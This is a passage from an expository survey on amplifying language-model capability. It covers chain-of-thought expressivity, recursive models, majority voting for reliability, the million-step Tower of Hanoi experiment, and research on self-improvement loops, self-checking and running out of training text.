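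*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of intermediate steps it writes. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no transformer without written steps can decide, for maps of every size, whether a route of one-way links connects two points. Letting the number of steps grow with the logarithm of the question's length (about ten steps for 1,000 tokens) barely helps. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, which reads symbols one at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

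These theorems concern an idealised transformer, and they show only that suitable weights exist. Training might never find them.

A single chain of thought also has to fit into the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. Recursion avoids this limit. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes recursion as a stack of frames. For each subproblem, the model opens a new frame, works there without access to the other frames, and returns only the answer to the parent frame. The model then discards the working, so it takes up no room in the parent frame's context.

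In theory, most of the benefit of recursion comes from depth, which people had hardly tested. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that if each context can grow only polynomially, a plain chain of thought stays within P, while recursion of unlimited depth reaches EXP, the class that Hubinger had found for weak HCH. Recursion to a fixed number of levels is no stronger than having one model repeatedly summarise its own work.

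### Errors and votes

Small error rates also compound with depth and length. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a chain of 1,000 steps finishes without a mistake only about 0.004% of the time.

Voting can repair this. Suppose five copies do each step independently and the majority wins. A step now fails only if at least three copies are wrong:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

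About one step in 100,000 then fails, so a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 99% of the time. A task of a million steps would have about ten failures on average, and the chance of having none is about 0.005%. Nine votes per step bring the success rate back to about 99%. A task a thousand times as long therefore needs fewer than twice as many votes per step, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build large trees.

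All of this depends on the copies making errors independently. An average error rate of 1% could mean that every step goes wrong 1% of the time, or that 1% of steps always go wrong. In the second case, a chain of 1,000 steps contains about ten on which every copy makes the same mistake, and voting can't correct them. Voting even increases the error rate on steps where copies make the same mistake more than half the time. If they make it 60% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of nine 73%.

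Christiano had worked on this problem in October 2016 under the name *reliability amplification*. He saw that combining many decisions makes a system more capable but less reliable. If ten decisions each have a 1% chance of being bad, their combination has nearly a 10% chance of being bad. If this happened in every round, the chance of failure would soon approach 1, so each round would need a second step to lower the error rate again.

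His scheme was to draw three agents, let them talk, have each propose an action, and have all three vote on which proposals they approve of. If 1% of agents are bad, the chance of drawing two or more bad ones is about 0.03%. One bad agent among three is harder to handle, because a simple majority requires the two good agents to give the same answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. The three agents will nearly always disagree, and unless the good ones can recognise each other's answers as good, voting can't push the error below 1%.

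Long projects are harder because, although three agents may each begin with a sensible plan, once they adopt one agent's plan, the other two may not understand it well enough to take over if that agent fails later. Christiano's scheme requires them to agree on a version of the plan that any of them could continue. He also assumed that the agents are about equally able, since a much smarter bad agent could persuade the other two.

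Reliability amplification is easiest when a task has one right answer that copies can match exactly and everything a copy needs to know fits into a short message. The most successful experiment on long tasks used a puzzle with both properties.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Merrill and Sabharwal report that *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 reasoned worse as problems required deeper chains of dependent operations. This early result was discouraging, but GPT-4 is now an old model.

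In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested newer reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves. According to Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, beyond which their success rate quickly fell to zero.

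At least three replies appeared within weeks. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan called the collapse "an agentic gap" in the title of theirs, attributing it to limits on how the models could act rather than to their reasoning. An obvious objection of this kind, which Meyerson and colleagues also discuss, is that a model could write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

A steady error rate could also produce a collapse like this. A model that got 1% of moves wrong would solve the six-disk puzzle (63 moves) 53% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle (255 moves) 8% of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) 0.003% of the time. Its success rate would fall sharply even though it was just as good at the last move as at the first. The collapse alone therefore doesn't show whether models had reached a limit of reasoning.

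Sinha and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), studied how well models carry out a plan separately from how well they think of one. As Meyerson and colleagues describe the findings, models failed on tasks with many steps even when given a correct plan, but small improvements per step could greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. For example, a model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of completing 693. The two models would score almost the same on a test with short questions.

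Meyerson and colleagues then solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't trained to reason at length, and gave each call only one move to make. Each call received the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and returned the next move and the new position.

In place of a fixed number of votes, the system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a copy is right with probability p and the wrong copies all agree, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

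1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With a 1% error rate, requiring a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of getting through all the moves, and a lead of four about 99%. Reaching a lead of four takes little more than four votes for a typical step, fewer than always taking nine. GPT-4.1 mini made an error only about once in a thousand short responses, so a lead of three was enough.

This works only if the steps are small. If each copy had to write 1,000 moves with a 1% error rate per move, only 0.004% of the lists would be entirely right, and the system would take a very long time to produce two matching correct ones. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, but that with one step per call it grows only slightly faster than the length of the whole task.

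The system also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, on the assumption that such answers were more likely to be wrong. The error rate rose to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens. Discarding mattered mostly because different copies of the model tended to make errors on the same steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong on far more steps when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding those answers prevented some of these shared errors.

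One step needed 18 votes. The third peg's disks were listed from bottom to top, starting with 14 and ending with 2. In the published examples of wrong answers, copies read the list from the wrong end, took 14 to be the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Some wrote 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so the system counted their answers as two different candidates. The right answer was ahead anyway, but if copies that share a misreading all write the same answer, their votes count together and could win.

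The experiment shows that a model's error rate doesn't limit how long a task it can complete if someone can cut the task into small steps with checkable, matching answers. It shows little about how a loop would gain new abilities, because Meyerson and colleagues wrote the strategy into every prompt: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. They did this to test execution separately from what they call insight. Models also suggested this strategy most often when asked for one, but the puzzle is old and famous.

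### Finding a decomposition

Someone still has to find the steps, and in an appendix Meyerson and colleagues let the model do this for multiplication. Some copies proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, plus a rule for combining the answers, and other copies voted on the proposals. The system repeated this to a depth of five levels. With enough votes, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy, much better than a single call to the model. But schools teach a way to split up multiplication, so the model may have recalled the method rather than discovered it. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or can be split only in ways that nobody could feasibly discover.

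In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave the model more responsibility. Their system stores a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model little more than the prompt's length and opening. The model writes code that looks at parts of the text and calls other models on those parts, in loops if necessary. The variable works like Christiano's pointers, because it lets the model pass on text it has never read.

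The experiments varied how deep the calls could go. At depth 0, the model can write code but can't call other models as helpers. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths, the helpers can call their own helpers. GPT-5 used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its helpers. In the OOLONG test, the model has to label nearly every entry in a long list and combine the labels. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to consider nearly every pair of entries. In CodeQA, it answers questions about large collections of program files. The scores are out of 100.

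| Model and test | Plain model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

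Ought had hoped to show that deeper trees can do things that shallower ones can't. GPT-5's scores on OOLONG-Pairs are about the best evidence for this so far, but they are weak evidence because the test has only 20 questions and much of the improvement comes from storing the text outside the model, before any helper is involved.

More depth usually worsened the results of Qwen3-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zhang and colleagues found that the model often made syntax errors in its code, and when helpers could write code too, their errors passed upwards. The same scheme can therefore help a stronger model and hurt a weaker one. This is a bit like a universality threshold, except that the weakness here is bad programming, which developers can train away.

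*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tried to reproduce these results with other models and also found that deeper recursion caused problems. One level of recursion raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on OOLONG from 0% to 42.1%. On a simple search for one item in a long text, recursion lowered its accuracy from 100% to 70% and raised the time per question from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. With two levels, models kept making calls without stopping. These figures come from single runs of 20 questions, so only the large differences mean much.

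A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues tests most directly whether a model can find a decomposition. They compared GPT-5.2 alone, GPT-5.2 with recursive calls, and GPT-5.2 with both recursive calls and hints on how to split the problems. The test set was LongCoT-Mini, which contains hard problems made of subproblems that depend on each other. The table gives the percentage of problems each setup solved.

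| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With recursion | With recursion and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In logic and chess, the model could do most of the splitting without hints. In mathematics and computer science, it did much worse with recursion than without it until it got hints about how to split the problems. The same model could carry out the decomposition in all five subjects, so in those two it apparently had trouble finding the decomposition or choosing to use it. Other explanations are possible, because the comparison doesn't include GPT-5.2 with hints but no recursion, and the hints might have helped there too.

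Even in this test, the problems had been built out of parts, so a good decomposition was certain to exist, which isn't guaranteed for research problems. Still, models do seem able to get better at splitting problems. On OOLONG, worked examples in the prompt improved the model's first attempt at a decomposition, even when the examples were unrelated to the task. Training a small model on 1,000 records of a larger one working recursively improved the small model's scores by a median of 28%. These results don't show whether a model could keep improving by training on its own records.

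### Copies that don't learn

A more basic objection to all of these systems is that a language model's weights stay the same while it works. Each person in Yudkowsky's test had a day to learn something before they lost it, but a copy of a model doesn't have even that. AI researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem", and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed.

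In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in detail in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that understanding has to be in a model's weights. He imagined a group of human geniuses who are sealed in a virtual world for 100 years and come out with whole new fields of science. He doubted that a group of language models could do the same, however much they wrote to each other. Notes and longer context windows store information, but he thought they couldn't replace the change in a person who spends 20 years becoming an expert.

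In the comments, Byrnes proposed training a model from scratch on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context window and asking hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicted that the model would fail. Understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. The model has to build this understanding from nothing within one pass through its layers, then do it again for the next token. Human students don't have this problem, because after a few weeks the early concepts have become part of how they read.

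One commenter replied that writing out steps removes the limit on serial computation. The model could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation that suits it better than any textbook, so that its early layers could then pick up the concept quickly. The stored results for that passage would work much like changed weights. Byrnes answered that the model's own writing only makes the textbook longer, and that if no text can explain eigenvectors to this model in a single pass, its own text can't either. The commenter thought such a text was hard to rule out, especially if reinforcement learning had trained the model to write many explanations and notice which ones work, but agreed that current models are bad at this.

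Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem supports one of the commenter's points, that 10,000 written tokens allow 10,000 passes in sequence, so the number of layers isn't an absolute barrier. Byrnes had already accepted that a model can emulate a Turing machine without understanding what the machine does, but he set this case aside as unrealistic, much as Yudkowsky had excluded his example of a trained dog. The remaining disagreement is about what trained models can do in practice. Whatever a pass works out in its upper layers has to go through a single written token before the lower layers can use it, and nobody knows how much understanding can get through that way.

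It's also hard to say what evidence would count against Byrnes. When another commenter mentioned that models now do programming tasks that take people eight hours, including navigating unfamiliar code, he answered that this need not involve learning, because someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks by combining things they already knew. That may be true, but he could give the same answer for almost any success by a model trained on most of what people have written. The linear algebra experiment would avoid this problem, but nobody had done it when Byrnes proposed it, and it would require training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered text.

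Existing tests don't settle the matter. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field mostly treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, which is Byrnes's complaint. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark that tests whether a system can combine new facts with what it already knows and drop beliefs that the new facts have made out of date. These abilities are closer to what Byrnes has in mind than recalling a fact is, but still far from learning a new branch of mathematics.

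If Byrnes is right, run-time amplification should work well on problems, even very long ones, that need only familiar concepts, and fail on problems that need a new concept. The experiments so far fit this prediction, but none included a problem that needs a new concept. Byrnes allowed that future models might reproduce what a group of people could do in a minute, since people can't form many new concepts in that time either.

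Unlike run-time amplification, the full loop changes the model's weights after every round, through distillation. A concept that one round's copies struggled to put into words could therefore become part of how the next model reads. Byrnes doesn't think this would work, because he believes a closed system of language models can't come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. A commenter pointed to a system published two days earlier that seemed to do mathematics much as people do. Byrnes replied that it had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed.

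## Models trained on their own answers, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues trained PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, on the results of its own longer thinking (*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*). They gave it thousands of questions without answers and trained it on the answer it gave most often to each. Readers soon noticed that this resembled iterated amplification, with voting as the amplification step and training as the distillation step. One of them thought sceptics of Christiano's proposal now had a great chance to show where it fails, by finding the point at which capabilities stop growing.

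For each question, PaLM wrote 32 chains of thought, and a program picked the most common final answer. In one example, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses and adds a 20% tip. Two chains out of three reach $108, and the third omits the appetizer and reaches $96. The researchers trained the model on every chain that ended in the most common answer, whether or not that answer was right.

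On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, PaLM's accuracy with a single chain of reasoning rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. A vote among 32 chains had scored 74.4% before training, so one call to the new model was nearly as accurate as 32 calls to the old one, which is the aim of distillation. Voting with the new model raised accuracy further, to 82.1%. The model also improved on six test sets whose questions it had not trained on.

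These figures come from a single round, and people supplied the questions and a few worked examples for the prompt. When the model wrote its own training questions from ten real ones, its single-chain accuracy rose to only 66.2%. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out, so it works for sums and multiple-choice questions but not for essays.

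Researchers use "self-improvement" for many other systems too. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to loops with outside verifiers and teacher models, provided they run without people. Results from such systems are weak evidence about a *closed loop*, in which the model gets nothing from outside except the questions.

### When voting makes a model worse

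Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question are A, which is wrong, 35% are B, which is right, and 25% are C, which is also wrong. In a vote among thousands of samples, A nearly always wins. Training on the winner then teaches the model to answer A almost every time.

A gentler rule makes the process easier to follow. Developers draw two samples and keep the answer only if both agree. This happens with A 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), with B 12.25% and with C 6.25%. Dividing each by their sum gives the shares in the training data. If distillation copies those shares exactly and the process repeats, the model's answers change as follows:

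| Round | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 25.1% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 89.4% | 10.6% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |

Accuracy goes up slightly in the first round because B gains some of the share that C loses, so someone who stopped there would report an improvement.

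Voting helps on questions where the right answer is already the most common one. When PaLM's most common answer was wrong, fewer samples tended to agree on it, so it added relatively few chains to the training data. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by rewarding answers that match the model's current majority, and predicts that this will help as long as the majority is more accurate than a single sample.

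The table treats one question in isolation, but training on some questions changes how a model answers others. After training, PaLM's vote was right on 82.1% of the test problems, up from 74.4%, so on some of them the right answer must have replaced a wrong one as the most common. This is encouraging for the loop, because voting on a single question can never change which answer is most common.

A checker can directly change each answer's share of the training data. Suppose the model reviews its answers before training and accepts B 60% of the time, and A and C 40% of the time each. The training data then contain 34.0% A, 44.7% B and 21.3% C. B now leads, so voting would favour it from then on. Even without voting, B would reach 80% after five rounds and 97% after ten if the checker stayed equally accurate. A checker that accepted B 51% of the time and the others 49% would still put B ahead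 of A after four rounds.

Checking needs no outside signal, since the checker can be the same model with a different prompt. But a model that tends to answer A may also tend to accept A as a checker, in which case checking makes the results worse.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain by checking its own work. Let f(y|x) be the probability that model f gives answer y to question x, and let J(f) be the average quality of its answers, such as the share that are right. A checker g gives each answer a score, and a function w turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case, w is 1 for answers above some threshold and 0 for the rest. The reweighted model f[w] gives each answer with probability proportional to

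f(y|x) × w(score from g)

and the *generation-verification gap* is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. In the example with the 60% checker, the gap is 44.7% − 35% = 9.7 percentage points. Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room left for improvement, which is 65 points here, to get a relative gap of 15%. If distillation loses at most ε, one round improves the model by at least the gap minus ε.

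"Mind the Gap" (Song et al., 2024) sampled 128 answers per question from base models of several families and measured how much the average quality of a model's answers improved when the model filtered them using its own checks. On maths problems, the smallest models showed no improvement with almost every method of checking, even though they got some problems right. Larger models that reasoned before scoring an answer did show a positive gap between filtered and unfiltered answers, and the relative gap grew with pretraining compute.

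On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model. Qwen-2 72B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 41% of them correctly but could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense if a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise it either.

On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained substantially from filtering their own attempts. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points. The smaller models' results were surprising because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, so every model should have gained. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' pretraining data included people checking maths problems but not Sudoku. A check can therefore be easy in the sense of complexity theory and still not help a model that can't carry it out.

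They then ran the loop repeatedly on GSM8K with four models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it didn't last noticeably longer in the larger models. The early improvement was also partly misleading, because two of the models had mostly learned to write their answers in the required format.

Their other measurements suggest why the gap closes. When they held the checker fixed and used a stronger model to write the answers, the gap shrank, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. The answers also became less varied. A common measure of this is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the model had become more reliable on some problems while losing rare correct answers to others. This is what happens to B in the table.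 The models are old, and a better checker might keep the loop going longer, but a checker that improves more slowly than the model it checks will eventually do little to improve that model.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can improve by training only on its own output because it contains knowledge it can't easily use, and the training makes that knowledge easier to reach. This explanation is consistent with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that self-training cannot create information the model didn't already contain.

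Their main example is the model's own probabilities. A program can easily compute how likely a model is to write a given answer, but finding the most likely answer among all possible ones can be extremely hard. They call any process that moves a model towards the answers it is most certain of *sharpening*. In the version they analyse, the model's certainty about an answer y is the logarithm of its probability:

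r(y|x) = log π(y|x)

One way to sharpen a model is to draw many answers, keep the one with the highest r and train on it. Another is to use r as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of the second method gives each answer with probability proportional to

π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results, as the rule about two matching samples did. Sharpening would therefore push the model in that example towards A. It improves a model only where the base model's most probable answers are also its best. Huang, Block and colleagues found some support for this assumption. On competition maths problems, a small Microsoft model gave its correct solutions higher probabilities than its incorrect ones, and choosing the most probable of 50 samples often improved accuracy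 for other models too.

Their proofs concern how many samples sharpening needs, which depends on the base model's *coverage*, the probability it already gives to good answers. If the best answer has a probability of one in a million, 50 samples have only a 0.005% chance of including it, and filtering can only keep answers that were sampled. The filtering method provably succeeds when coverage is good enough. Reinforcement learning can succeed with less coverage if it is designed to explore unlikely answers, but its target is still the answer that the original model rates highest.

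These results are weaker evidence of a limit on capability than they may appear. Sharpening only searches for what the model already prefers, whereas decomposition can produce an answer that no single call would give, as with perfect chess and the solubility of sugar. Most closed-loop experiments have used voting or self-checking to amplify the model, so their failures count less against a loop that decomposes questions.

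### The closed loop against correct labels

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison so far in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They asked how closely training in a closed loop can match the same training with correct labels. Their main test was Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth (a knight) or always lies (a knave). For example, Anna says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ben were telling the truth, Anna would be a knight who had lied, which is impossible. Ben is therefore a knave, and Anna, who said so, is a knight. A puzzle with eight people has 256 possible combinations of knights and knaves.

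The same model wrote and checked the solutions, producing eight per puzzle and judging each one 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution counted as good if at least 60% of the judgments were favourable and as bad if at least 60% were unfavourable, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then trained the model to prefer the good solutions to the bad ones. In the comparison runs, a program that had the answers, called the *oracle*, labelled the solutions instead.

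Training began on puzzles with two or three people, and the test included puzzles with up to eight. In runs with a curriculum, a second round of training used puzzles with four or five. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, solved.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One closed round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
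| Three closed rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Closed curriculum | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| One oracle round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| One closed round, then one oracle round | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 53.2 |
| Oracle curriculum | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

The closed loop improved the model, even on puzzles larger than any it had trained on. But the gains shrank quickly, from 9.7 points in the first round to 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. The third-round gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and it is the best result from four thresholds. With the other three, the model was worse after the third round than after the second.

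Qi and colleagues report a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points between the closed loop and the oracle. The 13-point figure is a bit unfair because it compares one closed round with two oracle rounds. With one round each, the gap is about 6 points, and with a curriculum for both, it is 8.5. An oracle round still helped a lot after gains from closed training had slowed, so the model could have learned more.

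They conclude that closed training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Over three rounds, Gemma's pass@1 rose by 13 points, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Lucky guesses weaken this evidence, because 32 random guesses per puzzle would solve about 60% of the puzzles. On MATH500, a set of maths problems where lucky guesses should be rarer, pass@1 also rose while pass@32 stayed flat, but pass@32 started at 93.8% and had little room to grow.

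The closed loop did best when the model criticised and then revised each solution, for up to four rounds. Gemma 3 12B improved from 47.5% to 52.8% this way, compared with 53.6% for the oracle, and did slightly better than the oracle on the largest puzzles. However, the oracle had only one round of training and no revisions. A second oracle round had added nearly 7 points for the 4B model, so 53.6% is probably well below what training on correct labels could achieve.

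Revision didn't help Gemma 3 1B, whose accuracy stayed at 7.8%. In a test on 50 correct solutions, the 1B model accepted only 16, while the 4B model accepted 26. A checker that rejects most correct solutions leaves little to train on. In a sample of 100 solutions, one round of revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong ones but also made 12 correct ones wrong.

Crossing a threshold of this kind only gives a model a chance of improving, so it means less than crossing Christiano's universality threshold. Size doesn't guarantee success either. Qwen2.5-7B improved by only 2 points in the closed loop, compared with 13 with the oracle. On ordinary maths tests, closed training changed Gemma 4B's scores by between −0.2 and +2.9 points, and doubling the self-generated data from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs brought little benefit.

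### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that under some conditions models are much better at recognising correct facts than at producing them. The near-zero gap on trivia had suggested that self-checking is useless for facts. The researchers invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts then damaged recall more than recognition.

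Commercial models have a similar gap for facts that the web covers only moderately well. GPT-5.4 gave the right final score for about half of a sample of NBA basketball games from around 2013. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

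That is probably too optimistic, because a model is likely to find its own wrong scores convincing. Song and colleagues tested models on those answers, which may partly explain why they found almost no gap, although the models and questions also differed. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether a model could train itself on facts it only recognises.

They also found a case where checking can't help. After they trained models on an updated version of a fact, the models gave only the new answer, but when asked, they confirmed both the old and new answers. A checker that accepts two answers equally often can't move a model from one to the other.

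### A hundred rounds of addition

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained models on their own answers for far more than two or three rounds. They first trained a tiny transformer, with 14 million weights, on 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The model then answered 50,000 problems with 17 digits, and they trained it on those answers without checking them. They added one digit per round, and the model's accuracy was still nearly perfect at 100 digits. In another test, a model that had learned to copy strings of up to 10 digits could copy strings of more than 120 digits after about 100 rounds.

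The loop works because a model trained on sums of a certain length can often do slightly longer ones. Mistakes must have stayed very rare, or training must have corrected them. If each round had copied every earlier mistake and got 1% of the remaining answers wrong, only 43% would have been right after 84 rounds.

Sharpening doesn't explain this result well. The first model would presumably almost never have produced a correct sum of two 100-digit numbers, however many samples it drew, so sharpening had almost no correct answers to make more likely. Each model only had to manage the next step, as in Christiano's definition of reachability. The result shows that, in at least one case, a closed loop can continue for a long time and reach problems far beyond its starting point.

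This progress is still narrow, because the correct sums at the start determine a rule for carrying digits, and longer sums need more steps of the same rule. Lee and colleagues also chose the order of difficulty, and found that models fail badly if the problems get harder too quickly. Multiplication and finding the shortest path through a maze were harder, and the loop failed on them as mistakes accumulated. It recovered when the researchers discarded suspiciously short answers or used majority votes. Running this loop on mathematical research would require knowing how to make problems slightly harder, as adding a digit does for sums.

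### Models that write their own questions

In *self-play* systems, a model tries to work out for itself what to learn next. R-Zero (2025) starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger and a Solver. According to *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026), the Challenger earns rewards for writing questions that leave the Solver uncertain, and loses some reward for repeating itself. The Solver then trains on the questions. The Challenger should write harder questions as the Solver improves, so in principle nobody has to plan a curriculum.

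*Questioning the Questions* (2026) reports that the valid share of a sample of R-Zero's questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol. R-Zero keeps a question if between 30% and 80% of the Solver's answers agree with the most common one. This rule removes questions that the Solver finds easy, but the Solver's answers can also disagree when a question has no proper answer, and the rule increased the share of invalid questions. It would also keep the question about A, B and C, where 40% of the answers are the same wrong one.

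The researchers trained a small Qwen model on R-Zero's data and, separately, on a repaired version to find out whether the bad questions were doing harm. The two runs began similarly and then diverged. The average score on seven maths tests ended at 46.5 with the original data and 49.9 with the repaired data. So bad questions explain part of the decline, and better ones might let the loop run for longer. This experiment didn't test whether the model could have noticed the problem by itself.

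The number of useful rounds varies a lot between systems. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions with a search engine, so they get information from outside the loop. Even so, its models peaked after about 50 training steps, and later iterations added little or nothing. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to questions about images. Its 8-billion-parameter model improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual maths over three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, the last one the researchers ran.

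## Running out of human text, and what reasoning can add to data, 2022 to 2026

A model can improve by training on its own answers only if some of them are already good, and it gets most of its ability to produce good answers from pretraining on human text. So far, developers have raised this starting point by collecting more text. Once they run out, they will need amplification or an outside signal to raise it further. Dai's question therefore matters more if the supply of text is more limited.

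### How much text there is

*Will we run out of ML data?*, a 2022 paper by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues for the research institute Epoch AI, projected that developers would use up the world's high-quality text before 2026 and its low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. According to Epoch AI, the projection assumed a high-quality stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Meta passed that figure in April 2024 with Llama 3, trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

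The institute had by then raised its estimate for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be better training material than collections of books and papers, which increased the estimated stock about fivefold. Developers could also train on the same text several times with little loss, which increased the estimate by another factor of two to five.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised in 2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, based the new estimate on the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens. Their own estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They thought that between 10% and 40% of web text was good enough to use. If 20% is good enough, and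 repeated passes make it count as three times as much text, the effective stock is 306 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI rounds this to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 to 1,000 trillion. It expected a single training run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Epoch AI's newest estimate, in *AI in 2030* (2025), has the same range, and the largest training runs could use the whole stock before 2030.

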